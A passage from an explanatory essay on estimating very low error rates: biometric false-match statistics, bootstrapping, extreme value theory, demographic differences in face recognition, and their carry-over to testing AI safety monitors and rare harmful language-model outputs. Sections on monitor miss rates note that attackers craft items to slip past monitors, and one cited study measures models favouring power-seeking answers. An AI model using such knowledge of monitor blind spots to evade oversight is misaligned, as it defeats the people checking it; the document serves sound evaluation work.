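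Larger tests contain more overlapping comparisons. In simulations by Fogliato and colleagues, intervals that ignored this dependence became less reliable as the number of people grew from 5 to 100. They recommend a Wilson interval, a standard interval for proportions that behaves well near zero, calculated from an effective sample size that is never allowed to fall below half the number of people. If a 245-person test has no errors, the estimated variance is zero, so the method uses the minimum size of 122 and the 95% interval extends to about 3%. That allows for the worst possible wolf, a person who matches everybody, but the interval is too wide to show whether a system meets a limit of 0.01%.

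The international testing standard includes these remedies too. According to the contents list from Standards Australia, the annex with the Rule of 3 also covers bootstrap methods and variance formulas for several attempts per person.

A variance is still not quite what a tester needs after a clean test. The upper bound depends on the probability of seeing no errors at all, and two populations with the same variance can differ in that. Beta-binomial models calculate this probability directly. They assume that each person has a personal error rate drawn from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. The average rate is a/(a + b), and r is 1/(a + b + 1). A person then gets through m trials without an error with probability

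[b/(a + b)] × [(b + 1)/(a + b + 1)] × … × [(b + m − 1)/(a + b + m − 1)]

Michael Schuckers, a statistician whom the FIDO Alliance thanks for advice, applied this model to biometric error rates. The model's weakness is that the tester has to assume the shape of the curve, and a few errors are not enough to check that assumption.

### Resampling people

Bootstrapping avoids that assumption by treating the crew as if it were the population. The tester draws new crews from the old one with replacement, so some people appear more than once and others not at all, and measures how much the error rate varies between crews. Drawing single comparisons instead would lose the links between them. *Error analysis of pattern recognition systems* (Bolle, Ratha and Pankanti, 2003) therefore proposed the subsets bootstrap, which draws whole blocks of related comparisons. In a face or fingerprint test, a block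 holds all the comparisons that involve one person.

The FIDO Alliance prescribes these steps for a crew of n people with m transactions each:

1. Draw n people from the crew, with replacement.
2. For each person drawn, draw n − 1 templates belonging to other people, with replacement.
3. For each person drawn, draw m of that person's recorded transactions, with replacement.
4. Calculate the FAR for the resulting set of comparisons.
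5. Repeat all this at least 1,000 times and take the value that 80% of the results fall below as the upper bound.

Resampling the test crew takes some account of wolves, the people who cause unusually many false accepts. In the Alliance's simulation, 23 randomly scattered false accepts put a product right at the limit. If one person had caused all 23, that person would be absent from some resampled crews and appear two or three times in others. The 80% bound would then be roughly 0.014%, and the product would fail.

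But Fogliato and colleagues prove that the subsets bootstrap underestimates the variance of the FAR, because it resamples only one member of each pair. In a large crew, it captures about a quarter of the variance that comes from shared people, so the interval is about half as wide as it should be. A two-level version, which also resamples the comparisons inside each block, gives intervals that are too narrow as well. They advise strongly against both methods.

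The FIDO procedure closely resembles the two-level version. It draws impostors as whole people, but it draws a fresh set of templates for each impostor. As a result, a resampled crew never completely excludes a lamb, a person whose template attracts false matches from many people. The vertex bootstrap instead draws people and uses the comparisons among them, so both members of a pair vary. In the simulations, it worked well when errors were fairly common.

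Bootstrapping gives no useful bound when the test found no errors. Every resampled crew is drawn from the same error-free comparisons, so every resampled FAR is zero, and so is the upper bound. Mansfield and Wayman note that their variance formulas also give zero in this case, and refer testers to the Rule of 3. The FIDO Alliance also falls back on the Rule of 3. Its method therefore accounts for differences between people only when the test found errors, even though the effect of who happened to be recruited is hardest to detect when there are none.

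A tester could roughly estimate r by loosening the threshold until some false matches appear and checking whether a few people cause most of them. In simulations by Fogliato and colleagues, the correlation was higher at higher FARs, so an estimate from a looser threshold would probably be too high, which is the safer error. That is only a guess for real matchers, because the menagerie changes so much with a system's settings.

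### Fifty scenarios, 10,000 transcripts

Tests of AI monitors often have the same structure. A developer may write 50 scenarios, such as one in which an AI agent copies customer records to an outside server, and generate 200 transcripts of each. A script may insert 200 dangerous topics into each of 50 prompt templates. A few red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, may each submit hundreds of variations on a favourite trick. Items from the same scenario, template or red-teamer resemble each other, so a monitor that catches one is likely to catch most of the rest.

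Suppose the monitor misses none of the 10,000 transcripts, which come from 50 scenarios with 200 transcripts each. If the transcripts were independent, the miss rate would be at most 0.03% at 95% confidence. But if the correlation within a scenario is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9. This reduces the effective sample to about 480 transcripts and raises the bound to roughly 0.6%.

This adjustment is approximate. The value of r is assumed, because a test with no misses gives no information about how misses cluster. The bound also depends on how miss rates vary between scenarios. If about 6% of scenarios have a miss rate of just over 10% and the rest have none, r is 0.1 and the exact bound is about 0.6%, as the adjustment gives. Under a beta-binomial model with the same r, it is about 0.2%. Both are well above 0.03%. In the worst case, where a monitor catches either everything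 in a scenario or nothing, the 50 scenarios count as 50 trials and the bound is 5.8%.

Generating more transcripts from the same scenarios hardly helps. At r = 0.1, the effective sample size for 50 scenarios cannot exceed 500, even with a million transcripts. Spreading the same 10,000 transcripts over 500 scenarios, with 20 each, raises it to about 3,450 and lowers the bound to 0.09%. Writing 450 more scenarios is far more work than running a script for longer, which is probably why many tests generate many transcripts from few scenarios.

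Results from templates filled with topics need a further correction. A monitor may have trouble with a particular template or topic, just as a false match may come from a wolf (a person who easily matches others) or a lamb (a person whom others easily match). Grouping the results by template alone has the same flaw as the subsets bootstrap, because it ignores the dependence among results that share a topic.

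### Error bars for AI evaluations

Machine-learning researchers took up these methods quite recently. In November 2024, when most published test scores for language models had no error bars at all, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommended clustered standard errors, a technique from the social sciences. The formula starts with the ordinary standard error and adds a term for every two questions from the same group:

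SE²(clustered) = SE²(ordinary) + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here n is the number of questions, sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two different questions in one group, s̄ is the average score, and the sum counts each such pair in both orders. If a model tends to get whole groups right or wrong, the products are mostly positive, and the standard error grows.

Miller applied this to Anthropic models on three public tests. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each text passage, and MGSM has the same mathematics problems in ten languages. The last two columns below follow from the ratios of the standard errors, treating all groups in a test as equal in size:

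| Test | Questions | Groups | Clustered ÷ ordinary standard error | Effective questions | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 | 0.5 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 | 0.3 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,900 | 0.1 |

These tests measure ability, and errors on them are fairly common, so their values of r may not apply to a monitor that rarely misses. Still, they suggest that assuming r = 0.1 is not pessimistic. At r = 0.3, the 10,000 transcripts would be equivalent to only about 165 independent ones, and zero misses would support a miss rate of at most 1.8%. Miller also advised developers to publish the number of groups next to the number of questions, which would let readers do this arithmetic.

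The clustered formula can't measure uncertainty for a monitor with a perfect score, because every difference from the average is zero. It also relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent samples approximately follows a normal distribution. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that this is a poor basis for tests with fewer than a few hundred items, and that many evaluations are now that small or have strongly correlated questions. It found that bootstrap intervals also perform badly on such tests, and that Bayesian intervals and better-chosen conventional ones are much more reliable. For clustered data, the number of groups must be large, not just the number of items. DROP's 588 passages may be enough, but 50 scenarios are too few.

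By July 2026 the necessary statistical theory was already available. *evalci* (2026) presents a software library for clustered and paired comparisons of language models, and says that every routine in it is decades old. According to the paper, the field had lacked a standard tool that accepts results in the form evaluations produce, including repeated answers to the same question. Such a tool can group transcripts by scenario only if the developer has recorded which scenario each one came from.

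## Estimating rates too low to count

To estimate a false match rate (FMR) of one in a million, the Rule of 30 requires 30 million comparisons between different people. Comparing about 7,750 people with one another gives that many, but a tester needs more people because the comparisons aren't independent. AI developers may care about even rarer events. A model that answers a billion queries a day would produce a one-in-a-million failure about a thousand times a day. When errors are too rare to count, a tester can make far more comparisons, extrapolate from the scores that came closest to an error, or test mainly where errors are likely and adjust the estimate to account for that.

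### 200 billion iris comparisons

Since 2001 the United Arab Emirates has checked the irises of foreign visitors against a watch-list. In *Results from 200 billion iris cross-comparisons*, Daugman (2005), who invented the matching algorithm, compared every pair among the 632,500 irises on that list. The algorithm turns each iris into a 2,048-bit code and measures the distance between two codes as the share of bits that disagree, so a small distance means a match.

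Codes from different eyes disagree on about half their bits, as two series of coin tosses would, so Daugman fitted a binomial distribution to the fraction of bits that disagreed. Neighbouring bits are correlated, and the spread of these fractions implies that a comparison is equivalent to only about 216 independent tosses. Because people tilt their heads, the software tries seven rotations and keeps the closest match. Daugman adjusted for these extra chances to match with the formula for repeated attempts.

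| Distance threshold | Observed FMR | FMR from fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.302 | 1 in 8 million | 1 in 42 million |
| 0.282 | 1 in 284 million | 1 in 2 billion |
| 0.272 | 1 in 13 billion | 1 in 16 billion |
| 0.262 | 1 in 200 billion | 1 in 140 billion |
| 0.250 | None | 1 in 2 trillion |
| 0.220 | None | 1 in 5,000 trillion |

Daugman gives the last two curve values, and the other four follow from the same calculation, using his reported mean and spread. The curve is five to seven times too low at 0.302 and 0.282, although it seems to fit almost perfectly on a plot. It does better at the next two thresholds, where the observed rates are based on about 15 pairs and one pair, respectively.

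Daugman's *Probing the Uniqueness and Randomness of IrisCodes* used these rates to set thresholds. An operator multiplies the size of the database by the number of searches and picks a threshold at which that many comparisons carry an acceptable risk of a false match. Checking all 60 million people in the UK against each other to find anyone enrolled twice would take 1,800 trillion comparisons. Daugman recommended a threshold of 0.22 for this and about 0.32 for checking one person against one record.

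At 0.22, the curve implies about 0.36 false matches in the whole UK search. That estimate relies on a rate 25,000 times lower than the lowest he observed. Still, if the curve were seven times too low there as well, the search would produce only two or three false matches, which officials could check by hand.

### Extrapolating the tail of the scores

Daugman had a good reason to choose the binomial distribution, because comparing bits is rather like tossing coins. For most matchers, there is no such reason to choose a particular curve. Extreme value theory, which engineers use to estimate the chance of exceptional winds and tsunamis, avoids this problem by modelling only the highest scores. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance estimation methodologies using statistical models* (2024) explains how to apply it to the FMR, but not to the false accept rate (FAR) of whole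 transactions.

The tester picks a high cut-off u and looks at how far scores exceed it. For a large class of smooth distributions, these excesses approximately follow one family of curves, the generalized Pareto distribution, as *ExGAN* (2020) explains in a paper on generating extreme samples. For a decision threshold t above u, this gives

FMR(t) ≈ (share of scores above u) × [1 + ξ(t − u)/σ]^(−1/ξ)

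The scale σ measures how spread out the excesses are, and the shape ξ determines how fast the tail decays. According to *Extended Generalised Pareto Models for Tail Estimation* (2011), a positive ξ means a heavy tail, in which very high scores remain fairly common, and a negative ξ means that scores have an upper limit. At ξ = 0 the tail is exponential and the second factor becomes exp(−(t − u)/σ).

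If the cut-off u is too low, the fit includes ordinary scores that don't follow the curve, and if it is too high, few scores remain to fit. ISO/IEC tells testers to try many values and choose one near the bottom of the range where ξ stays steady. They then plot the fitted distribution against the real scores to check the fit, and must report a confidence interval with the result.

Suppose a tester makes 40,000 independent comparisons and none reaches the decision threshold of 60. The zero-error bound is about 1 in 13,000 at 95% confidence. But 400 scores, or 1%, exceed 30, and the best fit to them is ξ = 0 and σ = 4. The estimated FMR is then 0.01 × exp(−30/4), or about 1 in 180,000. With 400 scores, ξ has a standard error of about 0.05, so values of 0.1 either way are still plausible. The best σ changes along with ξ:

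| Shape ξ | Scale σ | Extrapolated FMR |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 4.4 | 1 in 9.4 million |
| 0 | 4.0 | 1 in 180,000 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 1 in 43,000 |

Even the worst of these is about three times better than the zero-error bound, so the near-errors add information. But the best and worst differ by a factor of about 220, and the gap widens as the threshold rises.

Schuckers (2012), in *A Proposed Method for Scaling of Identification False Match Rates*, tested a related method on data not used to make its predictions. The method applies to searches of a whole database, where the highest score decides whether there is a false match. Schuckers built artificial databases of 5,000 or 10,000 people and sampled 100 or 500 people from them. The method used each sampled person's highest score against the rest of the sample to predict the threshold at which a given share of searches of the full database,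 such as 1%, would end in a false match. In 100 repetitions of each setting, the 95% intervals contained the right threshold 90 to 96 times. The worst result came from using a sample of 100 to predict the threshold for a database of 10,000.

This is encouraging, but Schuckers drew the scores from smooth textbook distributions and said the method still needed testing on correlated scores and real data. *Evaluation on Biometric Accuracy Estimation Using Generalized Pareto (GP) Distribution* (Yamada and Matsunami, 2021) applied the Pareto method to face, gait and voice scores and reported a gain of about five to ten times, which apparently means that the method can replace a dataset that much larger. This gain is useful but far smaller than Daugman's 25,000.

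### Twins and other separate causes

Extrapolation assumes that whatever produced the moderately high scores also produces the very high ones, which may not be true if the population includes identical twins. Suppose a town of 8,000 people has 32 pairs of identical twins, so that one in a million of all possible pairs are twins. At a threshold of 80, the curve fitted to the matcher in the example above gives an FMR of about 1 in 27 million. If 90% of twin pairs also score above 80, the true rate is about 1 in 1.1 million, or 25 times higher. A random sample of 40,000 pairs has only a 4% chance of including any twins, so the curve would probably fit the tester's data well and the tester wouldn't notice the error.

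ISO/IEC warns that relatives typically add a small second peak among the highest scores. It considers the method still valid if the fitted scores reflect that peak, and recommends separate estimates for distinct groups where the differences matter. Neither measure helps if the sample contained no relatives. Hunter found in *Modeling the upper tail of the distribution of facial recognition non-match scores* that gender, glasses and age difference also strongly influence the tail.

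A badly chosen curve can also give a wrong estimate when there is no hidden group. *Defence Against the Modern Arts* (2019) criticises FRStat, a program that assigns error rates to fingerprint comparisons in forensic casework. The program's curve falls faster than the actual distribution of scores for prints from different sources, so it significantly underestimates the risk of a wrong identification.

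### A few wrong labels

Labelling mistakes in the test data can make a very low error rate look much higher. Suppose a test set contains 10,000 images, ten of each of 1,000 people, and someone has filed five of them under the wrong names. Each misfiled image matches the other nine images of its real owner, so the test counts 45 correct matches as false ones. The set has about 50 million pairs labelled as different people. If the true FMR is 1 in 10 million, the matcher also makes 5 real false matches, and the measured rate is 50 in 50 million, or 1 in a million, which is ten times the true rate.

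The remedy is to inspect every apparent false match, which is easy when there are only 50. But a reviewer who throws out every pair that looks like one person may also throw out twins, which would make the measured rate too low. Daugman's watch-list probably contained no double enrolments, or someone had already removed them. In his earlier tests, two images of the same eye differed by only 0.02 to 0.11 on average, while none of the 200 billion pairs differed by less than about 0.26.

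Labelling errors distort tests of AI monitors at much higher error rates than in authentication, because people often disagree about what is harmful. If 5 of 1,000 transcripts labelled harmful are harmless and the monitor correctly doesn't flag them, the test counts five extra misses. A monitor with a true miss rate of 0.1% would then have a measured rate of about 0.6%.

### Importance sampling

Another approach, importance sampling, is to test more heavily where failures are common and then correct the estimate for that oversampling. Let p(x) be the probability of an input x in real use.

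1. Choose another distribution, q, that produces more failures.
2. Draw inputs from q and record which ones fail.
3. Give each failure the weight p(x)/q(x), so that inputs drawn too often count for less.
4. Add up the weights and divide by the number of inputs drawn.

Suppose one harmful message in 10,000 is in cipher, and a monitor misses 1% of those and none of the others. Its overall miss rate is one in a million, and estimating it by the Rule of 30 would take 30 million harmful messages. The tester instead uses 6,000 harmful messages, half of them in cipher, and gives each cipher message a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. If the monitor misses 30 cipher messages, the estimate is 30 × 0.0002 ÷ 6,000, which is one in a million.

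The method can fail badly if q undersamples some of the failures. Suppose the monitor also misses 1 in 100,000 of the ordinary harmful messages. The true miss rate is then 11 in a million, but the 3,000 ordinary messages have only a 3% chance of including a miss. The estimate is therefore usually about 1 in a million. If the sample does include an ordinary miss, that miss has a weight of about 2 and raises the estimate to more than 300 in a million.

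### Rare outputs in small models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared importance sampling with extrapolation on very small language models, with one, two or four layers. They estimated how often a random input would make a particular token, or piece of text, the model's top choice for what comes next. They used eight kinds of input, such as hexadecimal strings and jumbled English words, and drew every token independently. For each model and kind of input, they ran about 4.3 billion samples to establish the true probabilities and picked 256 tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. They then limited each method to 65,536 runs of the model, too few for plain sampling to catch most of these events.

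One importance-sampling method raised the probability of each input token separately, according to how much it pushed the model towards the target. The other changed one token at a time in a random walk, so it could find combinations that work together. A simple extrapolation method fitted a normal curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. A more complex one split the model's internal activations into two uncorrelated parts and paired every first part with every second part, turning 65,536 real samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones.

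Both importance-sampling methods beat both extrapolation methods. The random walk was better on larger models and the simpler version on smaller ones. The normal-curve method did barely better than guessing the same probability for every token.

These results are probably too favourable to all the methods. Many of the raw estimates were zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted them with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens, which a tester facing an unknown failure would not have. The true values are also uncertain for the rarest tokens, which occur only about four times in 4.3 billion samples. Importance sampling also works only if it finds some failures. Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolating from the model's internals, despite its poorer results, because it might still work when failures are too hard to find. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper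 Evaluation* (2026) pursues this idea for similarly rare events, with a method that works on activations instead of text.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) studies whole answers from larger models. For a given query, it alters the model's activations to make a version that gives harmful answers more often. It then weights each of that version's answers by how much more or less likely the original model was to produce it. With 500 samples, it can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

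Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of rare behaviour in stages. Their program keeps the prompts with the most extreme responses, generates variations whose responses are at least as extreme, and repeats. If three stages each keep a tenth of the prompts, and a fifth of the last group reach the target, the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000. They measured excessively long answers in 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and repetitive answers in the ten open-weight ones, with as few as 200 evaluations. But the prompts come from random points in another model's representation of tokens, and the estimates varied substantially with the choice of that model. The researchers say their figures do not estimate how common the behaviour is in deployment.

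### Forecasts from the riskiest queries

A query that a model nearly always refuses may still occasionally produce a harmful answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance of this the query's elicitation probability. A developer who tests 1,000 queries and sees no harmful answer can still measure these probabilities and use them to forecast the largest one among 100,000 queries.

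The method converts each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p). It takes the ten highest scores and fits a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed it. A straight line means the scores again have an exponential tail, the ξ = 0 case of the Pareto formula. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.1%, and the riskiest in 1,000 has 1%. Then −ln p has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it falls by another third with every tenfold increase in queries, the elicitation probability will be 4.6% for the riskiest query in 10,000 and about 13% for the riskiest in 100,000.

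To test this, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For four Anthropic models, they used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been much further off. Fitting a log-normal curve to all the scores gave an average error of a factor of about 250. Its forecasts were also too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail method. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake because they make a model look safer than it is.

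Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute. A more realistic test sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and looked for a keyword, and the average error was only a factor of 1.5. The method also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions about misaligned actions, such as seeking power, under 100,000 system prompts. When no prompt in the sample had made the model favour the bad answer, the method's forecasts of how often prompts would do so were off by a factor of about 11 on average. The log-normal curve was off by a factor of more than 10,000.

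The main weakness is that the test queries and the later ones came from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who change their queries in response to the model, and they never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond the test. A line through ten points also depends heavily on which queries were sampled.

### From model behaviour to monitor misses

These AI studies all estimate how often a model does something, not how often a monitor misses it. To forecast a monitor's misses the same way, researchers would need a set of harmful items and a continuous measure of how close the monitor came to missing each one. For a classifier, that measure could be how far the score is above the threshold. For a language model whose verdicts on the same transcript vary, it could be the share of 100 runs that fail to flag the transcript, much like an elicitation probability.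 Whole-number ratings would work less well because many items would get the same rating.

*Extreme Binary Classification* (2026) comes closest to this. It adds a safety margin to a classifier's threshold and uses extreme value theory to estimate how often the classifier would still miss a new positive case. The paper assumes the tail is not heavy. If it were, the margin might have to be so large that the classifier would flag nearly everything.

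The distribution of harmful items is a harder problem. Importance weights require p(x), the probability of each item in real use, and for misuse that depends on what attackers choose to send. Sampling live traffic can partly address this, but attackers also look for whatever the monitor misses. The scores of ordinary harmful items are of little use in predicting how often an item written to evade the monitor will get through, just as comparisons between strangers are of little use in predicting how often a biometric system will accept one twin as the other. An extrapolated miss rate would therefore apply only to attacks made by the same methods as those in the test, and only for as long as attackers kept using those methods in the same way.

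## How the choice of impostors changes the rate

A false match rate (FMR) is an average over pairs of different people, so it depends on which pairs the tester picks. Testers have usually paired people at random or compared everyone with everyone else. The choice of pairs matters a lot for faces, because the software tends to give higher similarity scores to two women of the same age from the same country than to two people drawn from the whole world.

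### From random strangers to similar ones

Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) measured this for NIST in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*. They took photographs of applicants for US immigration benefits who were born in 24 countries, and split the photographs into two sets of about 442,000 with no person in both. They compared every photograph in one set with every photograph in the other, which gave 195 billion scores for each algorithm. They took the threshold from a separate experiment on police mugshots, where it produced an FMR of 0.00003, or about 1 in 33,000, for randomly paired people.

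The researchers then kept the scores and the threshold and changed only which pairs they counted. An annex, NIST's *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (2019), charts eight levels of similarity between the paired people for each algorithm. The first level pairs anyone with anyone, and the others require both people to share one or more of sex, age group and country. The photographs are good frontal portraits on white backgrounds, so blur is unlikely to explain the results.

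For an algorithm from Imperial College London called imperial_002, the printed values work out as follows:

| Impostor's similarity to the enrolled person | FMR, enrolled person from Poland | FMR, enrolled person from Vietnam |
|---|---|---|
| None required | 1 in 330,000 | 1 in 6,300 |
| Same sex and age group | 1 in 85,000 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Same country | 1 in 44,000 | 1 in 790 |
| Same country and sex | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 410 |
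| Same country, sex and age group | 1 in 11,500 | 1 in 210 |

In both countries, the FMR rises about 29-fold from the top row to the bottom. Across all 24 countries, the rise ranges from 12-fold to 83-fold, with a median of about 25-fold. No one in these pairs was trying to imitate anyone else, so even the impostors in the bottom row are zero-effort impostors.

Random pairing gives low rates because most random pairs are easy to tell apart. Suppose a population has ten equal groups and false matches occur only between members of the same group. Nine-tenths of random pairs then cannot produce a false match, and the overall FMR is a tenth of the rate within groups.

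Grother and colleagues call random pairing inappropriate for testing face recognition. They think the practice came from fingerprint testing, where engineers assume that genes have no clear influence on the fine detail of the ridges. If that assumption is right, the full cross-comparison in a FIDO test is easier to defend for fingers than for faces. NIST tells testers to measure the FMR of face recognition on pairs of similar age, sex and ethnicity.

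Random pairing measures only how often a person drawn at random from the test population would get in. But someone who finds a lost phone probably lives near its owner, and a thief with several stolen passports will use the one with the most similar photograph.

### Selfies and identity documents

The US Department of Homeland Security tested commercial systems this way in its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally. One track covered software that compares a selfie with the photo on an identity document, and a separate track covered deliberate fakes. The selfie track had 16 vendors and 1,632 volunteers, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*.

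Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that demographically similar impostors raised the FMR 11-fold for the median system. Only seven of the 16 systems had an acceptable FMR against these impostors. Ten systems met all of the Rally's performance thresholds, and five met its stricter goals. At least three systems must therefore have met every threshold without an acceptable FMR against similar impostors, so the thresholds apparently didn't require one.

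In an earlier round of government tests, 10 of 14 systems accepted similar impostors too often, according to Biometric Update's *DHS selfie biometrics evaluation for remote IDV shows range in performance*.

Shufti, one of the five vendors that met all the goals, published its counts. It reports 146 false matches in about 7.9 million comparisons, or 1 in 54,000. Among demographically similar people, it reports 50 false matches in about 250,000 comparisons, or 1 in 5,000. If the second set is part of the first, 3% of the comparisons produced a third of the false matches. Fifty errors would satisfy the Rule of 30 if the comparisons were independent, but they can't be with at most 1,632 people.

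### Twins

Identical twins are the extreme case. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2022), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 9a*, ran face recognition algorithms on photographs of 698 pairs of twins, most of them taken at an annual twins festival. They set each threshold to give an FMR of 1 in 10,000 among mugshots of different people of the same sex. For the five algorithms they highlight, all of which did well on ordinary mugshots, the results on the festival photographs were:

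| Pair | Share declared a match |
|---|---|
| Fraternal twins of different sexes | 2.9% to 16.2% |
| Fraternal twins of the same sex | 78.3% to 84.8% |
| Identical twins | 99.5% to 99.6% |

Face recognition algorithms falsely matched most identical twins, and the few pairs they didn't match included people wearing hats. Twins scored about as high as two ordinary mugshots of one person, so a threshold strict enough to separate them would also reject a great many genuine users. The algorithms did not get better at telling twins apart as they improved on mugshots.

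Many records from the festival were missing or contradictory, and the researchers discarded them. They also compared photographs of twins taken on the same day, which probably made the pairs look a little more alike. But neither problem could explain a rate nearly 10,000 times the nominal one.

Random pairs of people are hardly ever twins, although 0.7% of Americans are identical twins, according to Grother (2026) in *Face Recognition*, a talk given in June. He also quotes Apple's claim that Face ID has a false accept rate of about 1 in a million, and its warning that the probability is higher for twins, similar-looking siblings and children under 13. The 1 in a million figure therefore doesn't apply to someone with an identical twin.

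### One threshold for everyone

Nearly all deployed systems apply the same threshold to every user. Grother and colleagues criticise academic studies that instead set a separate threshold for each group to equalise FMR, then compare only the groups' false non-match rates (FNMR). That method hides the differences in FMR that users would encounter.

In the 2019 tests, those differences at a single threshold often ranged from 10-fold to more than 100-fold, while FNMR usually varied by a factor of less than three. False matches were two to five times as common among women as among men, and were also more common among children and the elderly. Several algorithms developed in China had low false match rates for East Asian faces, while most other algorithms had high ones. This suggests that the training data cause at least part of the difference.

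The differences persist in newer algorithms. Grother's talk includes figures for one, innovatrics_011, at a threshold with a nominal FMR of 1 in 33,000. Among men aged 20 to 35, the rate was 1 in 24,000 for pairs from Poland, 1 in 1,600 for pairs from Vietnam and 1 in 1,550 for pairs from Ghana. For pairs of one Polish man and one Ghanaian man, it was at most about 1 in a million.

Temoshok and colleagues apply their FMR limit of 1 in 10,000 to each demographic group separately, at one fixed threshold. When the tester pairs people within each country, innovatrics_011 meets that limit for Polish men at NIST's threshold but misses it for Ghanaian and Vietnamese men. Meeting the limit for every group would require raising the threshold until the Ghanaian rate fell to less than a sixth of its present value. If all rates fell in proportion, the Polish rate would then be about 1 in 155,000. Polish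 users would face more false rejections than if the threshold were set only to meet the limit for their own group.

### What an average hides

An overall FMR gives small groups very little weight. Suppose a test crew consists of young men, 90% of them from Poland and 10% from Ghana, and the tester compares everyone with everyone. Only 1% of the pairs are then between two Ghanaians, because a group's share of the pairs is roughly the square of its share of the crew. With the rates for innovatrics_011,

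FMR = 0.81/24,000 + 0.01/1,550 + 0.18/1,000,000 ≈ 1/25,000

This is slightly better than the rate among the Polish men alone, although the rate among the Ghanaians is 16 times higher.

Matching impostors to the enrolled person removes the easy pairs, but the average rate can still mislead because one country can dominate it. For imperial_002, the mean FMR over the 24 countries is about 1 in 480 when impostors share the enrolled person's country, sex and age group. Somalia, at 1 in 49, accounts for two-fifths of that mean, and the median country's rate is about 1 in 1,000.

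NIST's *FRTE Demographics* web page, whose table was last updated in March 2025, therefore gives several measures for each algorithm. It divides people into 50 groups by region, age and sex, and reports FMR for pairs from the same group. It lists the groups with the lowest and highest FMR, the ratio between those two rates, and the ratio of the highest rate to both the arithmetic and the geometric mean. The geometric mean is based on the average of the rates' logarithms, so one very high rate raises it less. In the country figures for the algorithm imperial_002, Somalia's FMR is about 10 times the arithmetic mean, 22 times the geometric mean and 330 times the rate for Russia, which has the lowest.

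### Why worst-group figures are noisy

The worst-group figure is the most useful of these for someone who might belong to that group, but it is the hardest to measure. Dividing a FIDO crew of 245 people into 50 groups leaves about five people, or ten pairs, in each group. If none of the ten pairs falsely match, the upper bound on that group's FMR is 26% at 95% confidence. NIST has enough photographs to avoid this problem for faces, but it doesn't always have enough data for other biometrics. In an iris evaluation, NIST gave no results for races other than black and white because the samples were too small. That was sensible, but a worst-group figure from such a test covers only the groups large enough to measure.

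Picking the worst of many groups also exaggerates the differences between them. Suppose all 50 groups have a true FMR of 1 in 10,000, and the tester has 30,000 independent pairs from each. The average group then produces three false matches. By chance alone, the worst group will typically produce about seven, an observed rate of 1 in 4,300, and there is a 92% chance that at least one group will produce none, which makes the ratio of worst to best infinite. With ten times as many pairs, the worst and best groups would typically have about 43 and 19 false matches, still more than a twofold difference between groups with the same true rate.

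A tester who suspects that one group has a higher false accept rate should therefore test that suspicion on new data. It also helps to choose a few large groups in advance and publish the number of people and errors in each.

When a product must pass in every group, a product whose true rate is above the limit in one group passes overall at most 5% of the time at 95% confidence, because it still has to pass that group's test. But a good product can fail by bad luck in any of the 50 groups. Suppose the tester uses the smallest zero-error test for a limit of 1 in 10,000, which takes 29,956 independent pairs per group. To pass all 50 groups nine times out of ten, a product would need a true FMR of about 1 in 14 million in every group. Larger tests that allow some errors fail fewer good products, but they need many more people.

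### Easy negatives and easy positives

Random pairs of faces are easy negatives, meaning cases that the detector should not flag and rarely does. The harmless messages in a test set for an AI monitor can be too easy as well. If they are recipes and holiday plans, a monitor for cyberattacks will flag almost none of them. It would be more likely to flag a security engineer's question about how a piece of malware works.

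Easy positives in a test set make the miss rate look too low. Suppose a monitor misses 1% of blatantly harmful requests and 40% of those that resemble routine work. On a test set with 95% blatant requests, its miss rate is about 3%. On a set with equal numbers of each, it is 20.5%. Both figures are correct for their test sets, but a reader who doesn't know the mixture can't tell what either implies for real use.

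Easy negatives can also lower the reported miss rate, because they affect the threshold. A developer who accepts a 1% false alarm rate and sets the threshold using recipes as the harmless messages can make the monitor very sensitive, so it catches nearly everything harmful in the test. Once security engineers start using the system, the same threshold may flag far more than 1% of their harmless messages. The developer then has to raise the threshold, and the monitor misses more harmful messages. Grother and colleagues describe the same effect in face recognition, where testing with similar impostors leads to a higher threshold and therefore a higher FNMR.

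## Measuring deliberate attacks

The impostors in the previous section, twins included, all presented their own faces and fingers. The US government guidelines by Temoshok and colleagues allow a biometric only in combination with a physical device, partly because the false match rate (FMR) "does not account for active impersonation attacks". Another reason is that faces and fingerprints aren't secret, since anyone can photograph a face and people leave fingerprints on whatever they touch. The guidelines rule out voice comparison altogether.

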